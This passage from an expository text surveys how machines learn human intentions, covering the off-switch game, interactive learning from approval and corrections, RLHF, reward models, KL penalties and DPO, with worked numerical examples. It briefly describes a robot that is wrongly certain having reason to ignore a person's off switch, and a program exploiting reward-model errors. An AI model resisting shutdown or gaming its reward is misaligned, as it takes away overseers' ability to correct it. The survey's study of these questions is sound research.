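which is more than 2 only if *q* is above 0.6. With equal stakes on both sides, then, the robot should defer only to someone who is right more often than its own best guess. Larger risks make deferring more attractive. If a wrong cut would bring down a wall and cost 100, a robot that is 95% sure would get 4.5 on average by acting. By waiting for a builder who is right only 90% of the time, it would get 8.05.

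Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car should know what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. But a robot that is wrongly certain of what an adult wants would have the same reason to ignore the adult. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

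### Comparisons, corrections and instructions

Switching a robot off is only one way of giving it information. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single method for learning from many kinds of human behaviour. They treat each behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw a list. Each option corresponds to something the robot might do, and people are more likely to choose options that correspond to what they want it to do.

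| What the person does | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to match the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there or carrying on as planned |
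| Gives an instruction | Every possible instruction | Any route that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

If *C* is the set of options, ψ(c) is the behaviour that option *c* stands for, and *r* is the person's reward, the probability of choosing *c* is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum covers every option c′ in *C*. β works much like the speaker's α. If β is 0, people choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which is also common in RLHF. When an instruction may stand for many routes, the formula uses their average reward.

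For example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, and it considers two equally likely explanations of what a person cares about. If the person wants to keep the rug clean, going around it is worth 1 and crossing it is worth 0. If the person is in a hurry, the values are reversed. The person compares the two routes and chooses the one around the rug. With β equal to 2, someone who cares about the rug would make this choice 88% of the time and someone in a hurry 12% of the time, so the probability that the person cares about the rug rises from 50% to 88%.

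The options determine what a robot can learn from a person's choice. In one of Jeon and colleagues' illustrations, the person compares two routes that both end at the goal, so the robot can learn about the person's preference regarding the rug but not whether the person wants it to reach the goal. The robot can learn this from a demonstration, because the person could have demonstrated a route that ended somewhere else. The state of a room can also be evidence of past choices. If the shoes by the door are in a neat row, someone probably wanted them that way.

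With this method, a robot can use a sentence as evidence about a reward. Nobody can score "Do not go over the water" directly, but the robot can compare the routes that fit this instruction with the routes that fit other instructions. It can then infer that the person dislikes routes over water, instead of only obeying the instruction once.

People also give descriptions. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues (2022) distinguished instructions about what to do from descriptions of what is good or bad. "Fetch the grey slab" is an instruction, and "Cracked slabs are dangerous" is a description. In their analysis, instructions worked better when the machine had little autonomy, while descriptions worked better when it would have to act independently. They also built a pragmatic listener that modelled how a speaker with given preferences would express them. In an experiment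 with human speakers, it recovered the rewards the speakers had in mind.

### Wrong assumptions about people

All these inferences can go wrong if the robot misjudges how people choose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid, robots did best when they assumed that the person was fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the person's choices. One that expected perfect behaviour also had trouble telling preferences apart, because many different preferences have the same best route.

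A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a locked door had blocked the way across the rug, the person would have had to go around the rug whatever they preferred. A robot that didn't know about the door would still become 88% confident that the person cared about the rug, when it should have stayed at 50%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The risk is probably most serious when the person did not intend their behaviour as feedback, because nobody showed them a set of options and the robot has to guess what the options were.

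It also matters whether people are trying to teach. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. The person wants one of two shapes. An L needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape needs both blocks at the side.

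A literal robot assumes that the person chooses any placement that fits the shape they want, without considering what the robot will infer. If the robot begins 80% sure that the person wants an L, and the person puts a block at the side, its confidence drops only to 67%, because it expects half of the people who want an L to do the same. It then puts the last block on top and completes an L. It would also have completed an L if the person had put a block on top, so somebody who wants the other shape cannot get it.

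A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top to make this clear, much as someone whose friend had a hat would say "hat". So if the person puts the block at the side, the robot infers that they want the other shape and puts its own block there too. A perfectly rational person who understands this can get either shape, however sure the robot was at first.

However, people who don't think about what the robot will infer may be worse off. If 80% of them want an L, and half of those put their block at the side, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape 40% of the time. The literal robot always builds an L, so it is wrong only 20% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac recognize the objection that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. They reply that these robots at least respond more to what people do, which gives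 people more control. This reply is good for people who use the robot often enough to learn how it interprets their actions, but weaker for first-time users.

A robot can't learn the right answer from any amount of evidence if that answer isn't among the possibilities it considers. The answer's probability starts at zero, and it stays there because each update only multiplies it. The ironic truck driver's meaning can't be inferred for the same reason. This also limits the protection that uncertainty provides in the off-switch game. A robot that has never considered that the builder might want the slab whole expects to gain nothing by asking, so it cuts the slab.

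### What language models infer

Language models don't need a designer to list the possible meanings, so in principle they can interpret requests that nobody anticipated. Cheng and Cotterell's pronoun and colour tests don't establish how often they get the meaning right, because the models had only the words. Without the three chips that the human listeners saw, a model could not consider why a speaker had chosen "darkish red" for that particular set. A fairer test would give a model the same chips and compare its choices with those of all the listeners, including those who chose wrongly, whom Cheng and Cotterell left out.

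## Teaching a machine by instruction and correction in a shared task

When a person and a machine can see the same objects, the person can tell whether the machine understood an instruction as soon as it acts. The person may then press a button, choose a better result, complain or rephrase. Researchers have built systems that learn from each of these reactions, mostly in small visible worlds with live people as teachers.

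### A game with no shared language

*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) turns Wittgenstein's builder and assistant into a computer game called SHRDLURN, named after Winograd's SHRDLU. The player sees stacks of coloured blocks and a picture of how they should end up, but only the computer can move the blocks. The computer doesn't have the picture and starts without any words. The player types a command in any language, and the computer lists possible results, with the most probable first. The player scrolls to the intended result and clicks on it, which moves the blocks and gives the computer an example of what the command meant.

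The designers supplied the operations, as they did for Beuls and Van Eecke's learner that answered questions. The computer can add or remove blocks, and it can select stacks by colour or position. A possible meaning *z* is a combination of these operations, and its probability given a command *x* is

p(z | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, z))

Here φ(x, z) records which words in the command occur together with which parts of the meaning, and θ gives each of these pairs a weight. All the weights start at zero. After each click, the program adjusts them slightly to reduce

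−log Σ p(z | x)

where the sum covers every meaning that would have produced the chosen result. (A small penalty also keeps unhelpful weights at zero.) The program needs the sum because several meanings can produce the same result, just as several programs could give Beuls and Van Eecke's learner the same answer.

If the player's first command is "remove red", the click links both "remove" and "red" to red blocks equally strongly. When the player then types "remove cyan", the program ranks removing red blocks first. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a pragmatic listener like the one in the Rational Speech Acts model. In their illustration, the literal listener gives removing red a probability of 60% and removing cyan 20%. But a player who wanted to remove red would probably have typed "remove red" again. Taking this into account lowers the probability of removing red to 24% and raises that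 of removing cyan to 38%.

Wang and colleagues paid 100 people to play, and each started with an untrained program. A game had 50 puzzles and took about an hour. For the ten players who had to scroll least, the program's top result was the intended one 48.6% of the time, or 52.8% with the pragmatic listener. For all 100 players, the figures were 33.3% and 33.8%. These averages include the earliest commands, given before the program had learned anything, so they mainly reflect how quickly it learned. The pragmatic listener assumes that players choose their words consistently, which explains why it helped the best players most. Twenty-two players never taught the program a language and finished mostly by scrolling.

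### Commands that users define

Scrolling through possible results works only when the list is short. A palm tree in a box of 36 cells, with ten colours to choose from, is one of about 10³⁶ possible results. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) describes Voxelurn, the successor to SHRDLURN. Voxelurn starts with a small programming language and lets users define new commands instead. If a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]", the program replaces the colour, direction and number with blanks, so it can also interpret "add blue left times 5". Users can also build definitions out of earlier ones, so that "add palm tree" stands for a trunk and leaves that someone has already defined.

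Seventy people qualified by copying a given structure, and 42 of them went on to build whatever they liked over three days. All of them taught the same system, so each could use the others' definitions. They wrote 2,495 definitions and built 230 structures. Of the last 10,000 commands that users accepted, 85.9% relied on language that users had taught.

This percentage shows that people preferred the taught language, not that it was close to ordinary English. Many definitions were abbreviations, such as "l" for "select left" or "br" for "brown", which a newcomer would have to learn. The researchers also paid bonuses to people whose definitions others used. When *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018) applied the idea to robots, participants used the built-in commands about as often as the taught ones. Most of the taught commands they used came from other people, and the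 method helped only participants with some programming experience.

### Approval as a value to predict

People who can't write a definition can often still tell whether a machine is doing well. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER for learning from such judgements. A trainer watches the program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict how much approval each action would get in the current situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. After a signal *h*, it updates its weights *w* by

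w ← w + step size × (h − w · f) × f

where *f* is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, and w · f is the approval it predicted. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped watching.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't count later rewards when it evaluates an action, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer considers the action's consequences before approving of it. Timing is harder to deal with because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a fast program may have taken several more actions by then. TAMER therefore divides the trainer's feedback among recent actions, in proportion to how likely it is that the trainer meant each one.

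Nine people trained programs to play Tetris. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. By their third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines on average, while most programs that learned without a trainer had cleared almost none by that point. The best program without a trainer eventually cleared more than 500,000 lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Training by approval therefore produced reasonable play quickly, but not expert play. In a second task, where a simulated car had to climb a hill, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

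### Why the same action can earn praise or blame

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's approval of an action depends partly on what the learner has been doing, whereas TAMER treats approval as a property of the action alone. They asked people to train a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without crossing some green squares. Some people first watched the dog walk straight through the green squares twice. Others watched it take an unnecessarily long detour, or the ideal route. Then every dog started on the detour, and people rated its first step from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from people who had seen the dog walk through the green squares, −18.3 from those who had seen it take the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen it take the ideal route.

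People seem to praise an improvement on the learner's usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning has a measure of this, called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. V(s) is the total expected if it follows its policy from *s* onward. The learner in the earlier example fetches a slab 20% of the time and earns 1 point for a slab and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.2, so fetching a slab has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Once it fetches a slab 90% of the time, the advantage is only 0.1. A trainer whose feedback matches the advantage will praise the same delivery less and less as the learner improves.

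MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, uses the feedback *f* to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters and α is the step size. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the learner getting more feedback on actions it takes more often. If people's feedback equals the advantage, the method settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

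TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer's praise weakens. Suppose TAMER predicts 5 units of approval for standing still and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer then gives only 1 for standing still. The prediction for standing still moves towards 1, and if it falls below 3, the weak praise causes the robot to move forward instead. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real wheeled robot. With COACH, any praise makes the praised action more probable.

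With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. It learned only three of them with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew what kind of feedback COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the method to the video game Minecraft, where the program had to learn from raw screen images.

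### Approval while an agent follows instructions

TAMER and COACH teach behaviour without words. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) used approval to teach an agent to follow written instructions. In their game, a human leader and a computer-controlled follower move around a three-dimensional world and collect matching sets of cards for a shared score. The leader types instructions and can press a positive or negative button at any time while the follower carries them out. The leader has a practical reason to give honest feedback, because the follower's misunderstandings lower their shared score.

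Before meeting any users, the follower learned from 8,790 instructions in games between two people. Suhr and Artzi then alternated between letting people play with it and retraining it on everything collected so far. They matched each button press to the action 0.2 seconds earlier and gave that action a reward *r* of 1 or −1. If an action had no feedback, it usually took the reward of the next action that had some. The parameters then changed in the direction

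c · r · ∇log π(action | instruction, view)

Since ∇log π equals ∇π/π, this is COACH's update with an extra factor, *c*. For the feedback data, *c* is at most 1, and it reduces the influence of old examples whose actions the current policy has become less likely to take. The dog experiment suggests that people may have had lower standards when the follower was worse, and *c* doesn't adjust for that.

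Over 11 rounds with 108 qualified workers, the share of instructions that the follower carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. To measure how much of this gain came from people learning to give better instructions, Suhr and Artzi had players work with either the original follower or the final one, without telling them which. The original follower now scored 70.4% and the final one 83.6%. The researchers attribute about 20% of the improvement to people adapting, so most of it came from the machine's learning.

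In a shorter experiment comparing ways of training, feedback on the follower's own actions was about as useful as the same number of new games between two people. This is encouraging because such demonstrations require a second person who already understands the instructions. A follower that began with only a quarter of the demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, though in the first round people rated only 2% of their games with it positively.

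### Reactions that the model interprets later

People also give feedback without pressing a button. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which a person describes three to five of ten abstract shapes, and a model that processes both images and text must select them. One shape might look like a bat to one person and a lowercase "w" to another. The person sees each selection and responds in ordinary language, perhaps with "correct, now select the rabbit facing right" or "no, that is a bird, try again".

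After each round of games, the researchers had the original version of the same model label each reaction in the conversations as positive or negative. They then retrained the playing model to repeat the selections that had drawn positive reactions. A model can judge reactions before it is good at the game, because recognizing that someone is annoyed doesn't require knowing which shape looks like a rabbit. Human annotators also found the reactions easier to interpret than the task. Groups of three agreed 93% of the time on whether the speaker was satisfied, but only 65% of the time on the correct selection. When the model labelled a reaction as positive, it was positive or neutral more than 90% of the time.

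The best version went through six rounds, and its success rate rose from 31% to 82% of games. Thirty-three people took part. When Chen and colleagues brought back the original model in the last round, it succeeded in only 33% of games, so the players' growing experience explains very little of the gain. Pairs of people always succeeded, though. The model's individual selections exactly matched a human annotator's only 53% of the time, up from 31%, but it could win more often than that because the players kept correcting it.

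Versions of the shape-selecting model that also learned from negative reactions did worse than those that used only positive ones. In contrast, Suhr and Artzi's follower learned more slowly without negative feedback. The number of possible actions may explain the difference. The follower had only a few movements to choose from, so ruling one out was informative, whereas ruling out one of the shape-selecting model's many possible combinations of shapes did little to identify the right one. The methods also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

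### Judging progress in a virtual house

DeepMind's interactive agents performed a wider range of tasks. In a simulated house called the Playhouse, one participant gives instructions or asks questions, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", and the other responds by moving, handling objects or speaking. The agents first learned the second role by imitating people. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) says imitation is a practical starting point because people are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that already shows rudimentary intelligence.

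Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then had people watch recordings and mark the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. They collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 recordings. From these, they trained a reward model that gives each moment of a recording a value *U*. If the only marks between an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂ are positive, training makes

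−log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

smaller, where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This raises the later value relative to the earlier one. If the marks are negative, the two values swap places in the formula. This is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, applied to two moments in one recording instead of two separate attempts. The agent's reward at each step is the change in *U*.

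With this training, the agent succeeded in 89% of its live interactions, which was 93% of the success rate of people in the same role and significantly better than imitation alone. Another agent, trained with hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly with people, so the human judgements reflected something that the programmers' rules left out. The researchers also twice collected feedback and retrained the agent on one task, building towers. It improved each time and finished with a higher score than people.

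However, the people who judged the agent were not its partners in the task. During reinforcement learning, it had no live partner at all, because the software replayed a person's recorded instructions. The raters had been told to reward relevant questions, such as "The white or the red one?" when someone asks for a ball. But a recording can't answer, so the agent couldn't learn from a partner's response. This may be part of why its movements improved more than its language.

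### What "No, this is a cylinder" conveys

Chen and colleagues' method reduces "no, that is a bird, try again" to a negative label, which the best version of the method then discards. The words contain much more information than that, and *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025) presents a robot learner that uses it. The learner may not know some of the words in an instruction, or even that the concepts behind them exist.

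Suppose the teacher asks for a red cube, and the robot picks up a red cylinder. If the teacher only says "wrong", the robot learns that this object was not the one to pick up, but it can't tell whether the problem was the colour, the shape or something else. If the teacher instead says "No, this is a cylinder", the robot also gets a positive example of "cylinder". Because the teacher is correcting it, the robot can infer that the object is not a cube, which gives it a negative example of "cube". The robot can use both examples with objects it hasn't seen yet, whereas "wrong" may only help it with the object in its hand. If "cylinder" is a new word, the robot also learns that there is such a category.

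Grice described this kind of inference. "This is a cylinder" would be irrelevant to the mistake if the object could also be the cube the teacher wanted. Rubavičius's learner draws similar conclusions from instructions. "The one red cube" implies that there is exactly one red cube on the table, so once the teacher has pointed it out, no other object there can be a red cube. In the experiments, learners that worked out such consequences performed better than those that didn't.

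The inference depends on understanding why the teacher mentioned a particular fact. If someone asks for a cup and then says "No, this is hot", the object may well be a cup, so a robot that treated every correction as a denial of the original word would learn something false. The teacher in Rubavičius's thesis is an expert on the task, which makes the corrections more reliable than those of a hurried user. Rubavičius also considers when the robot should ask before acting, weighing the teacher's effort in answering against the consequences of a mistake, much as in the off-switch game.

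### Time, small vocabularies and people who adapt

These methods take a lot of human time. Suhr and Artzi spent almost $16,000 over 11 rounds, or about 34 cents per instruction, to teach one agent to play one card game. Chen and colleagues spent $11,180 on about 7,000 games over four weeks, though this covered several versions of their method. DeepMind's five-minute recordings add up to about 30,000 hours of play, not counting the time people spent judging them.

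Chen and colleagues point out that learning from reactions would add no data costs to a product that people already use, because users react anyway. But those users would still have to put up with the early mistakes. Paid workers kept playing with a model that failed in more than two-thirds of its games, but customers might stop using it. Starting with a capable pretrained model should reduce this problem, which is also why DeepMind's agents began with imitation.

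The systems also learned only narrow skills. SHRDLURN can only add or remove blocks, and Suhr and Artzi's follower can only move, turn and stop. Chen and colleagues' model began with broad abilities, but they expect that training on the game made it worse at other things. Their shapes came from a pool of 912, and each game used ten. After a few hundred games per round, the model had probably seen most of the shapes, so its final score may be a poor measure of how well it would interpret descriptions of new ones.

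People adapt to the machine, which makes it harder to measure what the machine has learned. One SHRDLURN player used "the" in each of the first 20 commands and never in the last 75. Others tried both "remove" and "discard" before settling on "remove". Over time, the leaders in Suhr and Artzi's study gave fewer instructions that involved several cards at once, which were harder for the follower. Such changes can be useful, since people simplify their language for children too. But success can also rise because people have stopped asking for difficult things, even if the machine understands no more than before.

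Suhr and Artzi brought back the original model, as did Chen and colleagues. This comparison shows how much of the improvement comes from people adapting, but not whether the machine has adapted to those particular people. The same small group of workers played with Chen and colleagues' model throughout, so it could have learned their favourite names for the shapes. Testing it with new players would show how much of its skill carries over to someone who sees a bat where the regular players saw a "w".

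## Training on human preferences

The follower in Suhr and Artzi's card game learned from the leader it was working for. A language model usually learns from people who took no part in the conversation. They read its replies afterwards and choose the ones they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to write replies of that kind. For a language model, RLHF normally has four steps:

1. People write good replies to a set of requests, and the pretrained model learns to predict them.
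2. The model writes two or more replies to each of many requests, and people say which they prefer.
3. A reward model learns to predict these preferences.
4. The model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to where it was after step 1.

A model trained only to predict text will copy people's mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should learn that the misconception exists, but shouldn't state it as fact in half of its answers on the subject. Human judgements help to select the model's answers from everything it has learned.

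### Predicting the judge

With COACH, a robot could learn only while its trainer was giving feedback. This is impractical for programs that need thousands of hours of practice, such as those that learn to play Atari video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of what the program did, and trained a reward model to predict how those people would judge the rest.

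The person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. They could say that one was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. In some tasks, people found this easier than giving a numerical score. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the gap is 0, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the option with the higher reward 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The Elo system in chess predicts the winner of a game from the difference between two players' ratings in much the same way.

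Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P(the choice the person made). Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B. This quantity is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, in which case training narrows the gap between the scores. The formula for P implies that people almost never choose a much worse option, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

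They tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots without letting the program see its real score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took three to five seconds over each comparison. The program learned most of the tasks from between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify by hand.

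Christiano and colleagues describe their setup as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. The program had some control over the feedback it received. It trained several reward models and asked the person to judge the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, although this made performance worse in some tasks. It also kept requesting comparisons as its behaviour changed, which stopped it from exploiting errors in the reward model.

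### Summaries that strangers prefer

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. In earlier work, the people who compared summaries (labellers) had a different idea of quality from the researchers. So Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

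The labellers made 64,832 comparisons. Each choice between two summaries conveys at most one bit, so together they convey at most about 8 kilobytes, the size of a few pages of plain text. So little information could make a difference because the model had already learned to write summaries by predicting the ones people had written for their own posts.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. Part of the improvement came from length, because human feedback had taught the models to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the score of a 6.7-billion-parameter model by about 5 points, but people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. This model also wrote good summaries of news articles without any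 training on news.

The labellers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who would read nothing else. This is similar to Stöpler and colleagues' game, in which a speaker summarized a passage for a listener, except that the labellers had read the post and didn't have to use the summary for anything. They also didn't know what the poster had felt. One poster, who was about to go on a first date, wrote "terrified" in the summary, where the model put "a bit nervous and excited". The post contains some support for both, so a labeller can prefer the model's version, but only the poster knows which is more accurate.

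### The price of leaving the starting model

A reward model is a reliable guide only to the kinds of text it has learned about, and a policy that pursues its scores too far can end up with worse replies. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward. It keeps the policy close to text that the reward model has seen, and it stops the policy from always giving the same kind of reply. If *x* is the request and *y* the reply, training tries to maximize

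average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the starting model, which stays unchanged. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sum covers every possible reply. It is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of diverging. (It is a different β from the one that described how reliably people choose.)

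To find the best policy, think of each reply as having a net value of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. A reply's net value falls as its probability rises. If one reply had a higher net value than another, moving a little probability to it would improve the total. At the optimum, all the net values must therefore be equal, which gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

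Suppose a builder asks whether some slabs are good enough for a path. The starting model outputs "Yes" 90% of the time and "Yes, except the cracked ones" 10% of the time. The reward for the second reply is 1 higher. With β at 0.5, the second reply has a weight of 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74, compared with 0.9 for the plain "Yes", so its share rises from 10% to about 45%. With β at 0.25, its weight is 0.1 × exp(4), or about 5.46, and its share rises to 86%.

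Giving the better reply 45% of the time scores higher than always giving it, because of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for the better reply and 0 for the plain "Yes", always giving the better reply has an average reward of 1, but with β at 0.5 the penalty is 1.15, so the total is −0.15. Staying at 10% scores 0.10, and the optimum, 45%, scores 0.25.

The starting probability matters a lot. If the better reply had started at one in a million, it would reach only about 55 in a million even with β at 0.25. A reply that the starting model never gives still has zero probability after training, which is why RLHF depends so much on pretraining and demonstrations.

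The same formula can make a model give nearly everyone the same answer even when their tastes differ. Suppose that 73% of raters prefer a short answer, 27% prefer a long one, and the starting model gives each half the time. The reward model learns to score the short answer about 1 point higher, just as it would if every rater had the same mild preference for it. With β at 0.25, the trained model gives the short answer 98% of the time. People who want the long answer then have to ask for it, and the model can respond to that only if the reward model has learned that such a request changes which answer is better.

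Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can calculate it in practice. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples replies and improves the policy in small steps, so the policy only approaches the optimum.

### From summaries to any request

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied all four steps to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Most of the requests came from customers who had typed them into a page where OpenAI let people try its models. About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 requests and ranked sets of four to nine replies for about 33,000. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 requests, with replies scored only by the reward model.

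A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, but some of these follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, for example, A must also rank above C. Nine replies have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits of information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, fitting the training data too closely to predict new judgements well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each request together.

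The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was also given some examples of good replies. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the reply should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

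Demonstrations account for some of this improvement, but training on comparisons added to it. The labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.

A model that learns from 40 people might learn only what those people like. Ouyang and colleagues hired other labellers, who had produced no training data, and found that they preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the original labellers did. The researchers also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the original labellers. These models predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data they were trained on. The extra labellers came from the same agencies as the original ones, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the public would prefer.

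InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though more than 96% of the training data was in English. It had evidently learned something general about following instructions. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise or giving a long, hedging answer to a simple question. It also got worse on some standard tests, including translation from French, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced this decline.

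### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. One can rearrange the formula for the best policy to recover the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

This still contains Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same request. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. If y₁ is the reply a person preferred and y₂ the other one, the probability of that choice is

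σ( β log[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] )

where σ is the function that turns a gap of 1 into 73%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the model in training in place of π* and adjusts its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The builder's example confirms that this works. With β at 0.5, the probability of the reply about cracked slabs rose from 10% to 45.1%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, times 0.5, is 0.75. The probability of the plain "Yes" fell from 90% to 54.9%, and the same calculation gives −0.25. The two results differ by 1, which is the original reward gap. So the changes in the model's probabilities contain the same information as the reward model would.

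Each DPO update makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected reply less probable. The update is larger when the model currently ranks the two replies in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and replying to single messages. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO makes training simpler and more stable.

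DPO is also even less like a conversation than reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new replies and receives scores for them. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed set of reply pairs, so the model gets no feedback on the replies it is becoming more likely to produce.

### Written principles and AI judges

A language model can make some of the comparisons in place of people. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues cited work in which a language model judged replies for harmlessness and people supplied only a rubric, a written list of what to look for. An AI judge is cheap and can apply the same rubric to millions of replies. The rubric's writers still have to anticipate what matters, and the judge has to interpret the rubric as they meant it.

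Laboratories have since developed longer statements of principle, such as Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses the constitution. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of the training in good conduct was ordinary RLHF on chats. Later models learn first from documents about the constitution, then from examples of good replies, and then from reinforcement learning in a variety of situations.

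Claude produces much of this material. For one set of examples, it wrote a request for advice, reviewed and improved it, and answered it. It then reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. In other experiments, an AI judge discarded transcripts that showed bad behaviour. Filtering these transcripts with the preference model, Anthropic's name for the reward model it uses in RLHF, worked less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was a poor guide to good behaviour in these situations, where an AI acts on its own rather than in a chat.

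Kutasov and colleagues note that laboratories have greatly expanded "outcome-based" reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the result. These rewards need no judge, because a program can check, for example, whether code passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. As in a reference game, this works only where there is a checkable answer. If someone asks for a shorter version of a report, a program can count the words, but it can't check whether the right ones were cut.

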